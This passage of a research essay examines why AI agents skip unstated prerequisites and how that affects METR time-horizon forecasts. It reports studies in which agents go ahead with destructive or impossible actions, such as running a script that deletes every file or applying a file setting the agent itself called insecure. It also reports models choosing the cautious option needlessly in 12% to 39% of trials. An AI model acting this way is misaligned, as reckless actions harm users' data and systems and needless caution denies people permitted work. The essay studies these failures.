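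They then mixed in a second kind of training for one attempt in six, in which the reward was the share of these things that the agent found. The resulting agent found more of them than the agent trained only on tasks, however many steps it had, and it also completed more tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed without exploring first | Tasks completed after exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
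| Finished tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

In the failed runs, agents trained only on tasks had an action repetition rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error. With the mixed training, the repetition rate fell to 24.9% and the recovery rate rose to 20.1%. When Ye and colleagues changed the household, including what some actions required, the agent trained only on tasks did much worse, and the mixed training helped there too.

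The best objection also comes from the table. Training on finished tasks made the agent explore less but more than tripled the number of tasks it completed. If a task requires finding a key, the reward does favour attempts that find it. The training should do harm mainly when an agent has learned where keys usually are and then has to find one somewhere else.

Stronger models also explored far better. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of what there was to find, though its developers very likely trained it on finished tasks too. Evidently, this type of training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that fails to explore.

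Agents built on mid-sized commercial models sometimes fail to get the information they need. *ACCORD* (2026) sorts the failures of GPT-5-mini by whether the agent had ever obtained that information. The agent never obtained it in 8 of 30 failures on household tasks and 11 of 30 on tasks with simulated apps. Some agents found the right note or document but didn't open it, and wrote code for the format they assumed it had.

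### Attention to the request

The last explanation is that a model concentrates on carrying out the request and gives too little weight to whether the conditions for it are met. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call an extreme form of this "blind goal-directedness". They gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop, each containing something that should have made the agent stop or check. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted every file.

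On average, the agents showed an intention to go ahead blindly in 80.8% of the tasks, and they completed the unwanted action in 41.3%. Shayegani and colleagues describe three patterns in the agents' reasoning:

- The agent considers where to click and never whether to act.
- The agent recognises a problem and acts against its own reasoning. For example, o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure, recommended a safer one and then applied the insecure one.
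- The agent recognises a problem but goes ahead because the user asked. Claude Sonnet 4 did this when told to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk.

Most of these tasks test unsafe, ambiguous or impossible requests, so the 80.8% doesn't measure how often agents skip prerequisites. The second pattern resembles what happens when an agent writes "start the database" in its plan and never starts it.

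In a much simpler setting, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how far a model's actions depart from what it knows. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about the current state from its internal activity, and its preferences $g$ from its choices. The gap for an action $a$ is

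$$R = \max_{a'} E\left[g(Result(s,a'))\right] - E\left[g(Result(s,a))\right],$$

where $E$ is the average over the states the model seems to think possible. It is zero if the model takes the action that its own beliefs and preferences favour. Written reasoning cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's internal activity gave a less precise picture of the state afterwards. Reasoning thus seemed to improve the use of information more than the information itself. The estimate is rough, since the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of new choices after reasoning, with four actions to choose from.

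Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a third Li team, returned to the car wash and varied its distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance $d$ they calculated a score $s(d)$, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the score would be negative at every distance. In all seven open models they tested, it instead followed roughly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, shifted towards driving:

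$$s_{wash}(d) \approx s_{coffee}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0.$$

Six of the models began to favour driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only +0.9, so a shift of −2.5 brings it to −1.6. The unstated condition had some effect in every model, but it didn't override the effect of distance.

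The same team then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which changing a word or two removes the hidden condition, such as by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. When the condition applied, the five best of the ten models tested missed it in at most 4% of trials. But all ten also chose the cautious option unnecessarily, in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for people. Strong models can evidently apply an unstated condition when the question is a simple choice between two options.

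These pairs also cast doubt on the popular remedy of telling the model to stop and think. Such a prompt reduced blind goal-directedness in Claude Opus 4 from 63.3% to 21.1%, but every task in that test called for caution, so a model could improve just by becoming more cautious. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions with a hidden condition, but it made the model no better at telling the paired questions apart.

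A remedy that works alone may also fail inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt. When the same text was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

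### Which human causes carry over

Limited working memory explains many of the subgoals that people lose, but the explanation must be modified to apply to models. A model's context doesn't fade with time, so an hour's wait between two actions does no harm. A model can still fail to use a line in its context, and *ACCORD* has a separate label, "overlooked", for such failures. A reminder to start the database could help both a forgetful developer and an agent with a long history, so its success wouldn't show which problem it had solved. Varying the delay and the amount of intervening text separately would be more informative, since delay alone should affect only the developer.

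The explanation that people fail because they misrepresent the problem applies better to models. A model that treats the car-wash question as one about distance resembles the novices who sorted physics problems by their surface features. But a model's reasoning stays fluent as it fails, whereas people's reasoning tends to become less coherent, which may prompt them to look at the problem again.

Rewarding only finished tasks has an effect on models that closely resembles one seen in students, but the cause is different. Sweller argued that a specific goal can hinder students' learning because their mental capacity is limited. GRPO's effect doesn't depend on such a limit. GRPO changes the model between attempts according to which ones earned a reward, so changing the reward would remove the effect, but giving the model more capacity wouldn't.

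Acting against one's own stated reasoning resembles the inhibition problem that some psychologists see in patients with frontal damage. In a model, something other than the written reasoning may decide the action. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the model's preferred action had usually settled about halfway through its reasoning, typically 523 tokens before the choice appeared in the text. But inserting reasoning from a different decision changed the action to match, so the text does have some influence.

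Malek and colleagues' grid is an even clearer case of the same error, but with a different cause. Some of its routes require moving away from the target, and the Claude models often failed on long routes, as people do at the sixth river crossing. People seem to consider the backward move and reject it. In their written working, the Claude models proposed a path of two straight lines with one turn, checked it for obstacles and shifted it sideways if it was blocked. When they succeeded, their routes stayed close to the shortest possible even on large, crowded grids, where a wider search would sometimes have found a roundabout route. A person who avoids detours might only need to be told that going backwards is allowed, but these models would need another way of generating routes.

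## What skipped subgoals would mean for forecasts of task time horizons

Many AI forecasts extrapolate a single trend, the growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete. Whether the trend continues depends partly on why agents fail. If they fail mainly through small slips, a more reliable model should manage longer tasks of every kind. But if they often leave out steps that nobody mentioned, they could keep improving on tests that spell out every step while improving much less on ordinary work.

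### How METR measures task length

The trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The agent is typically several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

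To find a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. For a task of length $t$, the curve gives the chance of success as

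$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success, plotted against the logarithm of task length, is an S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% horizon, $T_{80}$, is the task length at which the curve equals 0.8. The forum user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

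### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. It found that the best model at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour and that horizons had been doubling every seven months, as the philosopher Toby Ord summarises in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

| Date of figure | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
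| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. This roughly matches the table, which shows a rise from 59 minutes to 40 hours, a little over five doublings, in 20 months.

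The later figures are much less certain than the early ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so few tasks remained that could distinguish between strong models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

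The November update therefore added much longer tasks, as well as some that need judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

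These weak results don't establish that the models skipped anything. A poor evaluation can include every necessary step and still ask an uninteresting question.

### A half-life for agents

Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. In each minute of human time that a task contains, the agent has the same chance of failing. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next unit of length, given success so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines in the same way as a radioactive substance:

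$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that failing any one subtask means failing the whole task. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. An enabling subgoal would be another subtask in the chain.

The formula predicts the horizon for any other success rate. Solving $2^{-x} = 0.8$ gives $x = 0.32$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

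GPT-5's reported 80% horizon is 25 minutes and its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, is even further from the prediction. In February 2026, METR first reported an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes and a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for it, a ratio of 0.07. The following month, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. If the 80% horizon had stayed the same, the ratio would still have been only 0.09.

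*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, which doesn't treat a task as a chain of steps. A Bradley–Terry score works like a chess rating, with the agent and the task as the two players. If the agent's strength is $T_{50}$ and the task's is $t$, the agent wins with probability $T_{50}/(T_{50} + t)$. This is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, and it gives a ratio of exactly 0.25. A task's length then measures its difficulty and implies nothing about how many steps it has.

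Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds an exponent $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}.$$

If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. For every model, $\kappa$ was below 1, typically around 0.6, and for humans it was about 0.37.

| Prediction or measurement | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
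|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.25 |
| Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$ | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first figures | 0.07 |

Skipped prerequisites could explain the low ratios, but a much more ordinary explanation produces the same hazard curve. An agent that leaves out a necessary step while planning is bound to fail, whereas an agent with a sound plan faces only small risks from then on. Across many runs, the hazard would therefore start high and fall.

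### Why unequal tasks flatten the curve

Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

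The overall 50% horizon is about an hour and a half. A constant hazard with that half-life would predict success on only about 2.5% of eight-hour tasks, but the mixture reaches 25% because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy half. The overall 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.22. An analyst who saw only the overall column would conclude that the agent's hazard falls as it works, though it is constant within each task.

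Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) works out the general case in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less (equivalently, the ratio is 0.25 or less), a mixture of constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of rising hazards. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises.

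The ratio isn't very reliable either. Zhao refitted METR's original data with a somewhat different method and got a $\beta$ of 1.11 for GPT-5, which implies a ratio of about 0.29. A co-author of METR's original paper warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR fits only two numbers per model, the curve's position and its slope, so if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall. Zhao also describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that allowed for unequal difficulty among tasks of the same length, which moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

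Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be only about 60% if the attempts were independent and succeeded with the probabilities given by METR's type of curve.

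If a model never thinks of a prerequisite, it should fail every attempt at the task, whereas random slips should ruin only some attempts. Skipped steps could therefore explain some of the many tasks that an agent always fails, but the agent would have the same record on tasks beyond its skill.

Zhao uses the repeated runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed in both shorter attempts as often as in the single longer one. In METR's original data, the five leading models succeeded in both of two attempts at a task more often than in one attempt at a task twice as long.

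The finding could mean that the risk grows as an agent works, as it would if early errors led to later ones. It could also mean that longer tasks are harder for agents per minute than shorter ones, possibly in part because hidden prerequisites accumulate. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations, because no task in the suite comes in several lengths. The finding also depends on assumptions, such as that the range of difficulty is the same at every length, and on which tasks are included. When Zhao used all the tasks in METR's larger 2026 suite, nine of the ten leading models gave the same result, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed on people.

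### A toy model of hidden prerequisites

A simple formula illustrates what would happen if agents failed in two ways. Suppose a task has $n$ routine steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability $r$, and $k$ hidden prerequisites, each of which it thinks of with probability $q$. If a single failure of either kind is fatal and all the chances are independent, then

$$S = r^n q^k.$$

In an invented example, a task has 300 routine steps with $r = 0.999$ and three hidden prerequisites with $q = 0.8$. The agent completes every routine step correctly 74% of the time and thinks of all three prerequisites 51% of the time, so it succeeds 38% of the time. Halving the routine error rate, so that $r$ is 0.9995, raises success to 44%, while halving the rate of missed prerequisites, so that $q$ is 0.9, raises it to 54%.

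The comparison depends on the numbers. With 3,000 routine steps and the same three prerequisites, routine errors would dominate. How the horizon changes over time matters more for forecasts. The horizons below, measured in routine steps, assume that tasks vary in length, with one hidden prerequisite for every 100 routine steps, and that each new generation of models halves the routine error rate.

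| Routine error per step | 50% horizon, every prerequisite stated | 50% horizon, prerequisites hidden, $q$ stays at 0.8 | 50% horizon, prerequisites hidden, missed rate also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 214 | 214 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 254 | 446 |
| 0.025% | 2,772 | 279 | 908 |

If agents don't get better at thinking of prerequisites, their horizon on tasks with hidden prerequisites soon stops growing, and it can't pass 311 steps even if they do routine work perfectly. If the rates of skipped prerequisites and routine errors halve together, the horizons on tasks with and without hidden prerequisites grow at nearly the same rate, and the first stays about a third as long as the second. Skipping prerequisites lowers the horizon, but it slows the horizon's growth only if agents improve at thinking of prerequisites more slowly than at everything else.

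### The argument for slower horizons

The case for expecting skipped subgoals to hold agents back on ordinary work can be put in four statements.

1. Some failures on long tasks are skipped subgoals.
2. Hidden prerequisites become more numerous as tasks get longer or less fully specified.
3. Agents improve at catching them more slowly than they improve at routine steps.
4. Horizons on loosely specified work therefore lag behind those on test suites.

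The argument depends only on a weak version of the opening statement, which the evidence supports. An agent in Minecraft failed because it lacked recipes, and models asked for complete lists of subgoals left out doors they had to open. The best objection is that even if the argument is correct, agents may skip prerequisites too rarely for it to matter, perhaps one in a thousand. No study has measured strict skipping in long tasks, and execution errors alone are enough to make long tasks fail.

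### Do longer tasks hide more prerequisites?

The argument requires longer tasks to have more hidden prerequisites. Longer tasks seem sure to have more prerequisites overall, but METR's suite may not have many hidden ones. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and fully specified, so that a program can score them and the test is fair to both people and agents. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. It is hard for an agent to skip a prerequisite for long when an error message reveals it.

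Cotra, who works at METR, raises a different objection. A one-hour task such as debugging a single failing test is hard to divide because each action depends on the one before, but a project that takes months can usually be divided among several people. Cotra suggests that most such projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the parts. Hidden prerequisites would then stop accumulating once projects passed a certain length.

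But somebody still has to divide the project. Cotra doubts that the scheme would fully work, and guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people who can't see the whole might itself be a two-month task. Missing a prerequisite during this division would be especially damaging. If the plan has no ticket for setting up the test database, the project will fail even if an agent completes every ticket perfectly. The planner in the tests on phones and smart-home devices made this kind of mistake by never creating a subtask for a required result.

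The strongest objection is that METR measures tasks by human completion time, which already includes the time people spend discovering prerequisites. If a professional takes ten minutes to find out that the tests need a database, those ten minutes are part of the task's length. A task with many hidden prerequisites therefore counts as longer, and the horizon needs no further correction.

This works only if prerequisites slow people down in proportion to the trouble they cause agents. That is at least plausible for METR's contractors, who come to the task with little background. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee could do in two hours. It is less plausible for an experienced developer at a company, who starts the database out of habit. The step adds a few seconds to the developer's time, but skipping it may stop an agent altogether.

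Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI don't always rise together, even within METR's suite. They estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for tasks longer than those in the suite, so difficulty could rise unusually fast over some range of longer tasks, or level off again.

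### How long does a week-long task take?

The objection about human times also depends on METR knowing those times. It usually does for short tasks, but people rarely finish very long tasks under test conditions, and hiring them to try is expensive. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), when nobody has completed a task, its creator or someone familiar with it estimates how long it would take. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November 2026 suite are estimates too.

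Measured times are also biased, because METR leaves out failed attempts. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight and a third gives up after ten. METR's method gives four hours, though the third attempt suggests that the task takes some capable people more than ten. The METR co-author accepts that counting failures as evidence that a task is longer would raise the figures. METR didn't count them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

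Failed attempts are particularly relevant to hidden prerequisites. If the third person gave up because they never discovered that the tests needed a database, leaving them out removes the very case in which the prerequisite was hardest to find. The official length then describes only people who found it. (This is an inference from the method. No published record gives the reasons for each failed attempt.)

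The forum user ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that makes all tasks look too short by the same proportion shifts the trend without changing its slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, which could change the slope, but this remains untested.

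Estimates may also be biased because people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people to predict how long they would need for everyday tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document or preparing food. Those who first listed the parts of the task gave longer estimates, which psychologists call the unpacking effect, and the effect was larger for tasks with many parts. Without a prompt, people evidently don't think of all the parts, so they leave no time for the ones they miss.

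Experts may make the same mistake when they estimate the length of METR's tasks, though this is an inference that neither Kruger and Evans nor METR tested. An expert who thinks of a week-long task as a whole may leave out the time for setting up servers or getting data into the right format. Long tasks have more parts, so the underestimate would probably grow with length. But someone who has built a task and a program to score it has already had to think about its parts. They are also estimating another person's time, and people may be less optimistic about others than about themselves.

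If the effect occurs, it makes agents look worse than they are. An agent that completes a task labelled 40 hours would get credit for 40 hours even if the task really takes people 60. If the latest horizon were 60 hours instead of 40, the average doubling time since March 2025 would fall only modestly, from about 3.7 months to about 3.4.

The two human tendencies would therefore bias the forecast in different directions. If agents overlook steps as people do, they should do worse on loosely specified work than the test suite suggests. But if the people who estimate task lengths also overlook steps, the suite understates agents' horizons. These errors wouldn't cancel, because the first lowers agents' success on tasks outside the suite and the second assigns the wrong length to tasks inside it.

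### Do agents improve more slowly at noticing what is missing?

The toy model suggests that the whole argument depends on agents improving more slowly at catching hidden prerequisites than at routine steps. This claim also has the least evidence. Among small models, size helped much less with landmarks than with the effects of actions, but this may not hold for the best models. Strong models from mid-2026 still often acted before gathering the required evidence, so the weakness remained, but this result doesn't show how fast it was shrinking.

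Some indirect support comes from the kinds of work where progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up to the same extent. A skipped prerequisite that produces no error is hard to check for, because a developer must think of the prerequisite before writing an automatic test for it.

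The main objection is that past forecasts have repeatedly been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100. The horizon of one working week (40 hours) in METR's November update is well above the January forecast, but so far below the revised one. The METR co-author had said the original trend pointed to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around mid-2027.

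This record is evidence against a general claim that some obstacle in long tasks will soon stop agents. It is weaker evidence about hidden prerequisites, because METR's tasks are unusually well specified. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are a better counterexample, because they come without instructions and the best models mastered them within eight months. If that is typical, agents are learning to find unstated prerequisites at least as fast as they are learning anything else, provided that the task contains some sign that they haven't finished.

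A direct test would use a set of long tasks, each written in two versions, one that states every prerequisite and one that leaves some out. Successive generations of models would attempt both. If the ratio of the horizon on the first version to the horizon on the second grew from one generation to the next, agents would be improving more slowly at finding prerequisites than at the rest of the work, as in the toy model with $q$ fixed at 0.8. If the ratio stayed steady, the trend on well-specified tasks would be a fair guide to how fast horizons grow on the other tasks, though not to how long those horizons are. METR's data can't provide this comparison, because each of its tasks has only one set of instructions.

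### The gap outside the test suite

The argument's conclusion has better support than the reasons given for it. Agents do seem to manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published on internal use of their models. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which would put the METR-based estimates at around nine hours and six hours. According to Naam, the gap has roughly tripled since June.

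Naam, an investor and writer, extrapolated METR's chart from scores on an index of general capability, because METR hadn't measured all the models. The estimates are also for the 80% horizon, which is sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. It wouldn't be surprising if they were off by a factor of two or three, but that wouldn't remove a 33-fold gap.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with current models. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

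Skipped prerequisites are only one of several possible causes. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result than when a program checks particular features. An agent can get every prerequisite right and still write code that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain. Experienced employees also know things about their company that the instructions don't mention. Some of these are prerequisites, but others are preferences about how the finished work should look.

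Agents' performance on very precisely specified tasks suggests that instructions do matter. In early 2026, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some of these tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form that computers can run). That was several times the horizon of the best model on METR's suite, whose instructions are less exact. We would expect a difference in this direction from the argument.

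But a compiler is also easy to test. An agent can run it on thousands of test programs and see at once which ones fail. An agent can learn about prerequisites from exact instructions before it starts, then use fast feedback to find any it missed. So far, tasks with one have usually had the other. An office task with vague instructions typically lacks fast feedback too, so an agent that skips a step may learn of it only when a person complains.
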